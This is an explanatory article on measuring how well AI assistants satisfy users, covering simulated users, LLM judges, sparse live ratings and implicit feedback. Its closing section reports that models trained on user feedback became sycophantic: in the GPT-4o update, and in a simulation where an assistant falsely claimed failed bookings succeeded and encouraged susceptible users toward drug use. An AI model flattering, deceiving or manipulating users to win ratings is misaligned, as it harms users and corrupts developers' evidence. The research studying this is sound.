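A simulated user has to converse realistically and, in many tests, also rate the assistant realistically. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups asked for help with planning trips, recipes, gifts and learning a skill, and rated the assistant from 0 to 2 on three measures of satisfaction. Outside annotators also rated the simulated users' conversations.

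| Measure | Human users | Simulated users | Annotators, same conversations as simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Practical usefulness | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| Variety of options | 1.66 | 1.91 | 1.61 |

The human and simulated users had different conversations, partly with different assistants, so the simulated users' leniency may not explain the whole gap in ratings. But the annotators read the same conversations the simulated users rated, and were still stricter on every measure. For recipes, the simulated users rated variety 1.59 on average, while the annotators rated it 0.65.

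The lack of variation is an even bigger problem than the leniency. Simulated users gave the top mark for detail in 99.7% of conversations, so their ratings were of little use for telling a good assistant from a mediocre one. They were also polite in 99.8% of conversations, compared with 4.7% for people, and wrote almost five times as much per turn as people did.

Such cooperative users can make an assistant look more capable than it is. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. One reason may be that people revealed information gradually. Short messages made up 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

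Zhou and colleagues scored how realistic simulated users were from 0 to 100, combining six comparisons with people. Four cover behaviour (style, the amount of information per message, clarification and reactions to errors), one covers task outcomes and one covers ratings. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, giving GPT-5-mini instructions based on the study's findings made some of its behaviour more human but lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

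GPT-5.1 rated the experience too high and task completion slightly too low. It overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the overall score by 18%.

### Which users a simulation represents

The people in *Lost in Simulation* came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the assistant. To choose the 18, the researchers ran tasks five times each with a simulated user and took three from every level of success, from 0% to 100%. The calibration error in the table is the average gap across these levels, in percentage points, between the success rates with people and with simulated users.

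| Group | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all US participants, success averaged 45.2%, close to the simulated average of 50%. But the assistant succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and in only 39.0% of attempts at those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers selected them. If the assistant's true success rate on a task is 15%, it has a 44% chance of failing five times in a row, so it would do better in almost any new test of a group of tasks chosen for five failures.

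This selection effect can't explain the difference between the two US dialect groups, because both worked from the same pool of tasks. The difference was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The choice of model for the simulated user also matters. On all 115 retail tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, but only 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who relies on simulations might therefore work on how the assistant uses its tools when people often misunderstand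 it and it needs to ask clearer questions.

### Simulated users with detailed profiles

*SimulatorArena* provides the strongest evidence for simulated users. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants, and the workers rated each interaction from 1 to 10. One instance of GPT-4o then played the users, and another rated the assistants. Adding profiles of how each person wrote and behaved raised the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. Describing how the person interacted worked best for maths, but for writing the simulated user also needed the person's background and document preferences.

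These correlations are across 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. In the writing task, people rated all the assistants about equally except two weak ones from the Phi-3 family, which account for six of the 27 groups. A simulated user that put those six groups last and ordered the other 21 at random would still reach a correlation of about 0.52. When Dou and colleagues later tested 18 assistants on writing, 17 had interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. Like the weaker judges in *GAUGE*, these simulated users seem better at finding poor assistants than at ranking good ones.

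The profiles also came from the real conversations that the simulated users were trying to reproduce, so a developer without such conversations may get worse results. Developers can instead have people hold the conversations and a language model rate them. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for writing, so part of the loss came from having a model play the user.

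### Varying the user's expertise

In many tests, the same instructions describe both the task and the user's personality, so a tester can't tell which caused a failure. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, ICLR 2026) separates the two. It combines each task with a reusable description of either an expert or a non-expert user and leaves everything else unchanged. An LLM judge then checks the conversation several times against each subgoal in a list, and the majority verdict counts.

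In one example, an expert asks for the cheapest flight, but a non-expert forgets to mention price. A good assistant asks the non-expert about price, while a poor one proposes a $6,000 ticket, which needs a manager's approval because it costs more than $5,000.

A user's expertise can change which assistant looks better. On a set of easy airline tasks, Chong and colleagues found that Mistral Nemo completed an average of 87% of the subgoals with expert users, while GPT-4o completed 79%. With non-experts, Mistral Nemo fell to 49% and GPT-4o rose to 86%. Counting only whether at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would have hidden most differences between expert and non-expert users, because five of the six assistants got the same score with both.

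These results probably come from very few tasks, and the models are now old. GPT-4.1 both simulated the users and served as the judge, and the researchers did not compare the simulated non-experts with real ones. The method is useful for finding assistants that depend on clear instructions, but it does not measure how much real beginners would struggle.

### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

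In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) asked annotators to compare assistants that helped simulated users find hotels and restaurants. Two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the assistant they thought the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same". Two LLM judges did the same task. The table also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance.

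| Who is compared | All choices | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 47.4% (κ = 0.189) | 65.1% (κ = 0.304) |
| An annotator and an LLM judge | 59.0% (κ = 0.337) | 76.3% (κ = 0.525) |

Ties explain some of the disagreement. Annotators chose "About the same" 22% of the time, but one judge did so for only 0.6% of pairs and the other for 7.4%. A judge that almost always picks a winner can report a preference where people see no difference.

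The judges' agreement may be higher simply because they are good at predicting what most outside readers will choose. It doesn't mean they understood the users better than people did. Suppose each annotator gives the more popular answer with probability *q*. Two annotators then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 65.1% when *q* is about 0.775. A judge that always gave the popular answer would agree with a single annotator 77.5% of the time, close to the 76.3% in the table. A user with unusual preferences would gain nothing from a judge that predicts the popular answer. Because language models played the users, nobody could ask a real user which assistant was better.

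*PersonaCUABench* shows that a rater can agree more with annotators yet be less accurate about the outcome. In addition to the simulated user's own rating, an LLM judge rated each run as an outside observer. The two annotators gave exactly the same score as the judge in 48.6% and 58.2% of runs, compared with about 37% for the simulated user. Yet the judge was worse at separating successful from failed action tasks, with an AUC of 0.56 against 0.62 for the simulated user's rating at delivery. The annotators and the judge may have agreed more because they had similar impressions of how the service looked from outside, which would not make either more accurate.

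### Separating taste from noise

Low agreement between raters may be a real finding when they are rating satisfaction, though researchers often treat it as a fault in the data. The wedding guest and the consultant, for example, should disagree about the two hotel assistants. In *SimulatorArena*, 78.5% of pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant gave different ratings, and 41.9% differed by more than one point out of ten. Taste may explain some of these differences, but the two people in each pair also had different conversations and may have used the scale differently.

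Repeating some of the items, as in the choice experiments, can show how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose raters choose between two assistants. *A* is how often two people make the same choice, and *R* is how often one person makes the same choice twice. If everyone is equally prone to errors, two people who prefer the same assistant will agree with probability *R*, and two who prefer different ones will agree with probability 1 − *R*. The share of cases in which two people really have the same preference is therefore

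shared preference = (*A* + *R* − 1) / (2*R* − 1)

If two people agree 65% of the time, the result depends heavily on how consistent each person is:

| One person repeats their choice | Two people have the same preference |
|---|---|
| 65% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 69% |

In the top row, all the disagreement is noise, and averaging over more raters will solve the problem. In the bottom row, two people want different things in almost a third of cases. Adding raters would only make the average of these conflicting preferences more precise, so the tester should look for groups of users who want the same thing. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues found about 65% agreement without ties but collected no repeated choices, so their result fits any of the three rows. Müller and colleagues can't separate taste from noise either, because each annotator rated a conversation only once.

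The second round of ratings should come at least several days later, with the items in a new order. Otherwise people may remember their answers and seem more consistent than they are. If the gap is very long, their preferences may have changed.

Repeating an LLM judge's rating measures only the judge's randomness. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models scored each answer ten times, and at least a fifth of the scores differed from the model's most frequent score. A majority vote reduces this noise, but ten votes from one model don't represent the tastes of ten people. Using several models doesn't fully solve this, because the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), like those in *GAUGE*, were not fully independent.

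### Validating a substitute

Before relying on annotators, simulated users or LLM judges, a tester can check them against a smaller set of ratings from people who resemble the intended users:

1. Collect the human sample. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users and then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes easy and hard ones. With 100 independent comparisons, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. With 400 it is about 4. Some people should rate the same items twice, so that the tester knows how much agreement is possible.

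2. Check single ratings and rankings separately. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) measures the average difference between human and model ratings of the same items, and then whether both sets of ratings put the systems in the same order. A judge that rates everything one point too high fails the first check and passes the second. It could still compare versions, but it couldn't estimate how many users are satisfied. The tester should also report how often people and judges call a tie.

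3. Calculate agreement for each group of users. If 80% of the sample are experts and the judge agrees with 80% of their choices but only 50% of the beginners' choices, overall agreement is a respectable 74%. With two options, 50% is no better than tossing a coin. Groups should reflect preferences as well as age or dialect, for instance users who like to approve each action and users who don't. It also helps to compare each figure with how often people within the group agree with one another.

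4. Spend extra human ratings on close comparisons. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two people agreed on 82% of the comparisons where the judge was most confident but on only 55% of those it found hardest. LLM judges also disagree more when assistants are similar. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), they agreed least when comparing two sizes of the same model, Qwen3. If people split 55 to 45 on such a pair, it takes almost 400 independent choices to distinguish this from an even split. The tester should then check whether the split follows user groups before declaring a tie.

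5. Repeat the check after replacing the judge, the model that plays the user or their instructions. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing only the simulated user's model moved the success rate by almost nine percentage points, which is more than the difference between many competing assistants.

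## Collecting ratings in live use and comparing versions

Few users leave a rating, so developers who want to know whether a new version serves users better have to learn as much as they can from a few ratings. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, called PULSE, in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They used it with OpenHands, an open-source coding assistant, and collected data from more than 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. The users were working on their own code, so they had a stake in the result.

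### How PULSE collects and predicts ratings

Each time OpenHands finishes a stretch of work, the chat window prompts the user to rate it from one to five stars. PULSE averages the ratings when a session has several. Users rated only about 5% of sessions. The 1,747 rated sessions used for the predictor averaged 4.07 stars.

Users mostly give these ratings at delivery. A programmer may run the code before rating it, but the rating won't reflect a bug that appears a week later. Averaging also loses the order of the ratings, which probably matters. A session rated two stars and then five gets the same 3.5 as one rated five and then two. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that satisfaction was highest when a stable conversation followed a poor start, and fell most when users kept up a consistent effort while the replies became less and less relevant. Storing the last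 rating as well as the average would preserve some of this information.

To fill in the missing ratings, Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict them from 15 features. They used a language model to classify the user's messages by mood, type of task and signs of seven problems, such as a misunderstood request or an unrequested addition. The other features came from the session log and were the number of messages and the use of five commands in Git, a system for managing versions of code. The two most informative features were the user's mood and whether the session included a "push", which uploads code to a shared store.

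The best predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the real ratings, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation in those ratings. Three language models that read the whole session did worse, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23.

PULSE compares two versions by randomly assigning one to each new conversation, so that both get a similar mix of users and tasks. If one person uses both versions in different conversations, their ratings are not fully independent, and a good experience with one version may make them stricter with the other.

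### Combining real and predicted ratings

PULSE uses a technique called prediction-powered inference to estimate the average rating of each version:

estimate = mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the rated sessions of version A average 4.10 stars. The program predicts an average of 4.00 for these sessions and 3.90 for the unrated ones, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is

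4.10 + 0.5 × (3.90 − 4.00) = 4.05

The rated sessions looked slightly better than the rest, so the formula lowers their average. If version B's estimate is 4.20, the estimated improvement is 0.15 stars. λ determines how much the predictions count. PULSE calculates λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ is close to zero when the predictions are unrelated to the ratings.

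A predictor that overestimates every session's rating by the same amount does not change the estimate. If it adds 0.6 stars to every session, the two averages become 4.60 and 4.50, but their difference is still −0.10 and the estimate is still 4.05.

However, the formula can't correct a bias in who chooses to rate. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 sessions, and users would give five stars to half of them and three stars to the rest, so the true average is 4.0. But only 8% of the users who would give five stars leave a rating, and only 2% of the others do. The developer receives 400 ratings of five stars and 100 of three, which average 4.6. A perfect predictor would reveal the problem, but one with a correlation of 0.29 removes only about 8% of the gap between rated and unrated sessions. The estimate falls to about 4.55, still far above the true average.

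Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with data on house prices in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. They made expensive houses two, five or ten times more likely to have a known price, then estimated how prices depended on income and other factors. Every method they tested gave biased results, including the ordinary analysis of known prices alone, because the chance of a price being known depended on the price itself. Several methods can correct the bias when the chance of a rating depends only on things the developer can observe, such as session length.

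In the OpenHands study, people who left ratings sent more messages than people who didn't. The predictor accounts for the number of messages, which may correct part of the resulting bias. But it doesn't show whether disappointed users tend to close the window without rating or are the most eager to complain.

Comparing versions removes only some of this bias. Suppose version B satisfies 60% of users, so its true average is 4.2. With the same response rates as before, its ratings average 4.71, and the improvement appears to be 0.11 stars instead of 0.20. If version B also makes its mistakes easier to see, and 4% of its dissatisfied users leave a rating instead of 2%, its ratings average 4.5, which makes it look worse than the other version even though it is better.

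A developer can check for this by choosing a few hundred sessions at random and using reminders or a small payment to get ratings for as many of them as possible. If the average rating for these sessions is well below the average of the voluntary ratings, satisfied users are overrepresented in the voluntary ratings. Reporting the response rate for each version also helps.

### How much the predictions help

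Chen and colleagues report that adding predictions made their confidence intervals 39.5% narrower on average, much more than a correlation of 0.29 should allow. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derived a rule for cases with far more unrated than rated sessions. A predictor with a correlation of ρ reduces the number of ratings needed by a fraction of about ρ², and the interval shrinks to √(1 − ρ²) of its former width. By this rule, a correlation of 0.29 should narrow the interval by about 4%, and a 40% reduction requires a correlation of 0.8.

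The results for the three types of predictor in the OpenHands study suggest where the difference comes from. The last column gives the narrowing the rule predicts.

| Predictor | Correlation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 | Plan or no plan | Memory setting | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 3% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 17.6% | 6.6% | 50.9% | 1.0% | 4% |
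| Random forest | 0.29 | 61.5% | 26% | 65% | 5.5% | 4% |

Logistic regression does about as well as the rule predicts, while the random forest does far better in three of the four tests. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to how well the predictor explains the sessions in each test. But narrowing an interval by 65% requires a correlation of about 0.94, which is hard to believe for a predictor whose overall correlation is 0.29.

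A more likely explanation is that the random forest had already learned from some of the test ratings. A random forest can almost memorise its training data, whereas a simple logistic regression can't, so the forest's predictions for those sessions would look much more accurate than its predictions for new ones. Song and colleagues tested the effect of this mistake, known as double-dipping. In the worst case, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time, and they were less than half as wide as the ordinary intervals.

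Developers can avoid training a program on the same ratings it predicts by dividing the rated sessions into five parts and predicting the ratings in each part with a program trained on the other four. Chen and colleagues did this to measure the predictor's accuracy, so the correlation of 0.29 is credible. If they had used the same predictions in the comparisons, the intervals would probably have been only a few per cent narrower.

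It is therefore safer to plan a comparison as if there were no predictor. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, which is roughly what the prediction errors in the study imply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 stars (about 3% of the average rating), a developer then needs around 1,340 ratings per version, or about 27,000 sessions at a 5% response rate. A predictor with a correlation of 0.29 reduces the number of ratings to about 1,220. With 150 ratings per version, the minimum in the OpenHands study, a developer can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 stars or more.

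### Changing the model or showing a plan

Chen and colleagues ran four comparisons. Two changed the language model. The third added a task list, which the assistant wrote at the start of complex jobs, showed to the user and updated as it worked. The fourth changed how soon the assistant summarised the earlier parts of a long conversation. The table gives the change in ratings with 95% confidence intervals.

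| Change | Real ratings only | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan to visible plan | 5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Memory setting | 3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The paper's main text gives slightly larger effects for the two model changes, 5.86% and 7.8%. Chen and colleagues compare these with the 3.1% for the plan and conclude that satisfaction depends more on the model than on the software around it. The results are only weak evidence that users care more about the quality of the work than about the process.

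The effects are too uncertain to rank. In the real ratings, the plan had a larger effect than the change from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if the narrower intervals are correct, the gap between 5.0% and 3.1% has a confidence interval of about −1.6 to 5.4 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5's 6.9% and the plan's 3.1% could be too. Without the predictions, only the drop in ratings with GPT-5 is statistically significant.

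Changing the model also changes the process. A different model may ask more questions, explain less or stop sooner, so users may have preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for the way it worked. The plan may also have improved the work, because writing a task list can help an assistant remember every step. To separate this effect from the effect of showing users the plan, a developer could compare three versions: one with no plan, one with a plan only the assistant sees, and one with a plan the user sees too.

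Showing a plan is a single display feature and can't represent the whole process. Most of the 14 attributes in *PrefIx*, including how often to ask for confirmation, have little to do with showing a plan. A task list that included an unapproved purchase would do little to comfort a user who was angry about it. The assistant also skipped the plan for simple jobs, which would reduce any average benefit.

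### Ratings and benchmark scores

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users rated it lower on four of the seven corresponding types of task. The difference was greatest for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark and 17.9% lower in the ratings. The two measures were most consistent for repairing the automatic checks that run when code changes, where GPT-5 was well ahead in both.

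The figures don't support the abstract's description of this as an "anti-correlation". The correlation is −0.18 in the paper's table and −0.11 in its text, while a calculation from the seven printed pairs of values gives about +0.30. With only seven pairs, the confidence interval around any of these figures includes both strong positive and strong negative correlations.

The rating differences are also imprecise, because some types of task had as few as 35 ratings. Even if each model had 35, the difference between two models would have a margin of error of about 14% of the average rating, and only two of the seven differences are larger than that. The benchmarks clearly failed to predict that users would rate GPT-5 lower overall, but the study can't show which kinds of work they fail for. Newer models have since replaced all three in the study, so a developer choosing a model today would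 have to repeat the comparison.

### What an average hides

If a visible plan raises the average rating by 0.13 stars, every user may be slightly happier, or 40% of users may give one star more, 27% one star less and the rest the same rating as before. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the developer should make the plan optional.

Comparing the same person's ratings of both versions would help, but few people rate both. If every session had an independent 5% chance of a rating, only one user in 400 would rate both of two sessions. In practice the share is probably higher, because someone who has rated once is more likely to do so again, but those who rate both may be unusual.

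A more practical approach is to name a few groups in advance, such as people who usually let the assistant work alone and people who interrupt it often, and estimate the effect for each. With two groups of equal size, however, detecting a difference of 0.13 stars between their effects takes about four times as many ratings as detecting an average effect of that size, or more than 5,000 per version. For small features, adding a setting that lets users choose may take less work than finding out who prefers what.

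### Edits, retries and abandonment

Users who never leave a rating still reveal something through their behaviour. Developers call this implicit feedback, and it is available for most sessions, but the same behaviour can have opposite causes:

| Behaviour | If the user is satisfied | If the user is dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the result | It was a good draft worth finishing | It contained mistakes |
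| Repeats the request | They want to see alternatives | The first attempt failed |
| Leaves the conversation | They have what they need | They have given up |
| Keeps the result | It works | They haven't noticed the error yet |

In the OpenHands study, for example, sessions with GPT-5 averaged 13.5 user messages, compared with 19.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users had given up early. Sessions with a visible plan also had fewer messages than those without one, averaging 13.2, but their ratings were slightly higher. (The paper's text reports an increase in messages with the plan, but its table shows a decrease.) A developer who used message counts to measure satisfaction would have to treat both lower counts as good or both as bad.

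The language model detected fewer signs of misunderstood requests with GPT-5 (18% of sessions, compared with 28%) and fewer signs of unfinished work. However, it checked the user's messages for these signs, so a user who left without complaining would count as having had no problem. The share of sessions with a push fell from 61% to 45%, which fits the lower ratings better.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, compared such signals with ratings from people using a commercial search engine. They collected 6,589 searches in which users gave the AI-written summary above the results a rating from 1 to 5, and tested the methods on 1,318 of them.

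| Method | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Simple rule based on clicks and reworded searches | 0.18 |
| Simple rule based on reading time | 0.29 |
| Language models that read only the search and the summary | 0.34–0.37 |
| Random forest with behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 |
| Language model trained to interpret behaviour in context | 0.46 |

The trained model predicted ratings best because it could use the context of each action. If someone spends a minute on a web page after reading the summary, the page may contain something the summary left out, or the summary may have made them curious about a related topic. The model compares the page with the search and the summary to determine whether the visit counts for or against the summary. Its predictions still explain only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, which under the PULSE formula would reduce the number of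 ratings needed by about 21%.

In the search study, automated scores for whether a summary was faithful to its sources correlated with satisfaction at only 0.03 to 0.08, compared with 0.23 to 0.32 for its relevance to the question. People can easily see whether an answer is relevant, but they would have to open the sources to find an invented detail. A program that learns from their ratings will therefore be poor at detecting such errors, even if it predicts the ratings accurately.

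Other researchers measure success by what happens to the work later. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, traced what became of code OpenHands had written. Their main measure, code survival, is the share of lines from one stretch of work that remain in the final accepted version. They could calculate it for only about 4% of roughly 152,000 stretches of work, because most left no code they could trace.

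Programs trained only on benchmark tasks were no better than chance at predicting whether code survived (AUC 0.45) or whether the project accepted the changes (AUC 0.48). The best program trained on real sessions reached an AUC of 0.69 for code survival. A user's request to remove or reverse something was a useful warning, since the success rate was 13 percentage points lower after one.

Code survival shows whether the work was useful, which a rating at delivery can miss, but it reveals little about the process. A programmer may keep code that took ten irritating corrections to get right, or delete good code because the project has changed direction.

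Another common measure is whether people come back. For Asta, an AI tool for scientific research, *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users gave a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of reports but clicked links in at least 15% of paper searches. Those who clicked were more likely to return than those who gave a thumbs up. They may not have been more satisfied, because people with a lot of research to do probably click more and return more often. Report quality seems to explain only part of why users return. The return rate was 62.3% after reports that a language model judged good and 54.7% after those it judged poor.

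### Estimating satisfaction from the conversation

Users can react to an answer in their next message, as in "thanks, that fixed it" or "no, I meant the other file". *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of 372 developers at Google, used a language model to classify the mood of such messages. It found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of roughly 36,000 turns, while the developers clicked a thumbs up or down in only 0.6%. Negative reactions were about seven times as common as positive ones, so the average mood of the messages would make an assistant look worse than its users think it is.

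Two researchers checked samples of the classifications and agreed with 85% of the negative ones, 69% of the positive ones and 75% of the neutral ones. The errors among the neutral messages matter most because about 75% of all turns were classified as neutral. If a quarter of those contained a reaction, the program missed more than twice as many reactions as it found.

A developer's average mood in one month correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether they used the assistant the next month. *Reading Between the Lines* therefore recommends the method mainly for finding conversations worth studying. Even an imperfect program can find hundreds of frustrated users in a large log, and a person can then read their conversations to see what went wrong.

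Studies that report much higher accuracy often compare the program with someone other than the user. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model's satisfaction scores matched the researchers' own review in more than 87% of cases. As in *PersonaCUABench*, agreement between outside readers doesn't show that either judged the user's satisfaction correctly. Language models' scores correlated with users' own ratings at 0.23 at most for coding sessions and, when the models read only the search and the summary, at 0.37 at most for search summaries. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) also found that general models estimated satisfaction from dialogue relatively poorly, even when given three examples, though it tested models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

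Written reactions can be more useful for their content than as a substitute for star ratings. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that language models made to their answers with and without the user's comments. With the comments, a larger share of the revisions improved the content instead of just the style. But Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of such comments to train models helped with short questions written for a test, but not with longer and more complex ones. A developer can learn from a comment such as "too many questions" what to change for one user, then run a randomised comparison to see whether the change also suits others.

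## Preventing high ratings that do not serve the user

Ratings become less trustworthy once a developer trains an assistant to raise them, or always releases the version with the highest average rating. An assistant can earn better ratings by doing better work, but also by flattering the user, reporting success it did not achieve, or leaving out a drawback, such as a hotel room's cancellation terms. Users who rate the work as soon as they receive it often can't tell the difference. Training can produce these behaviors without any intention to deceive, because it reinforces whatever earned high ratings.

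### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the new signal, combined with several other changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.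 Each of those other changes had looked beneficial on its own. The thumbs data probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much.

The checks before release had the same weakness. In a small randomised comparison, users seemed to like the new version, and it also did well in automated tests. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead with the release because of the positive signals from users. Such comparisons are partly based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model that has learned to please the people who give those ratings will tend to do well in them, so they were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

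In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would help less if flattery kept users coming back than if they grew tired of it.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown in simulation that training on user feedback can lead a model to manipulate and deceive users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They updated the model on this feedback and repeated the process over several rounds.

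In one setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it talked the user out of booking or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

In another setting, users told the assistant about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging them to give in, it learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. An average rating would hardly reveal this. If the encouragement raised those users' ratings by two stars, the overall average would rise by only 0.04 stars.

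Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they had an LLM judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lie, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Second, they mixed in examples of safe behaviour. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to stop the assistant from encouraging harmful behaviour. They did improve its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

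The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the models are now old. The experiments therefore show what training on user feedback can produce, but not how often it happens in real products.

### Why flattery earns high ratings

People seem to rate flattery highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two used scenarios from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the poster had done. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that took one of these two positions. The table shows how the approving replies changed people's answers, compared with the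 disapproving ones.

| | First scenario experiment | Second scenario experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first scenario experiment and the live conversations, they were 13% more willing to use the assistant again for similar questions. A developer who measured long-term satisfaction by whether people return might therefore reward flattery as well.

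The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because it had no neutral assistant. For the live conversations in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked the harshness more than they liked the praise. Nobody knew who had been right in these conflicts, so a greater willingness to apologise wasn't always an improvement. The scenario experiments are stronger evidence of harm, because the forum's readers had reached a clear verdict on who was right.

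Real assistants also tended to side with the user. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In the forum's cases, the models sided with the person in the wrong 51% of the time.

Participants described the approving assistant as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, so they seem to have believed they were getting an impartial opinion. A user who wants a second opinion may therefore give an agreeable assistant five stars by mistake, although the same rating is reasonable from someone who wants comfort.

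### Ratings before and after regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a similar problem in real use. They used language models to check 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai for the potential to weaken the user's judgement. A conversation could do this by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements for the user or scripting personal decisions that might go against the user's values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations.

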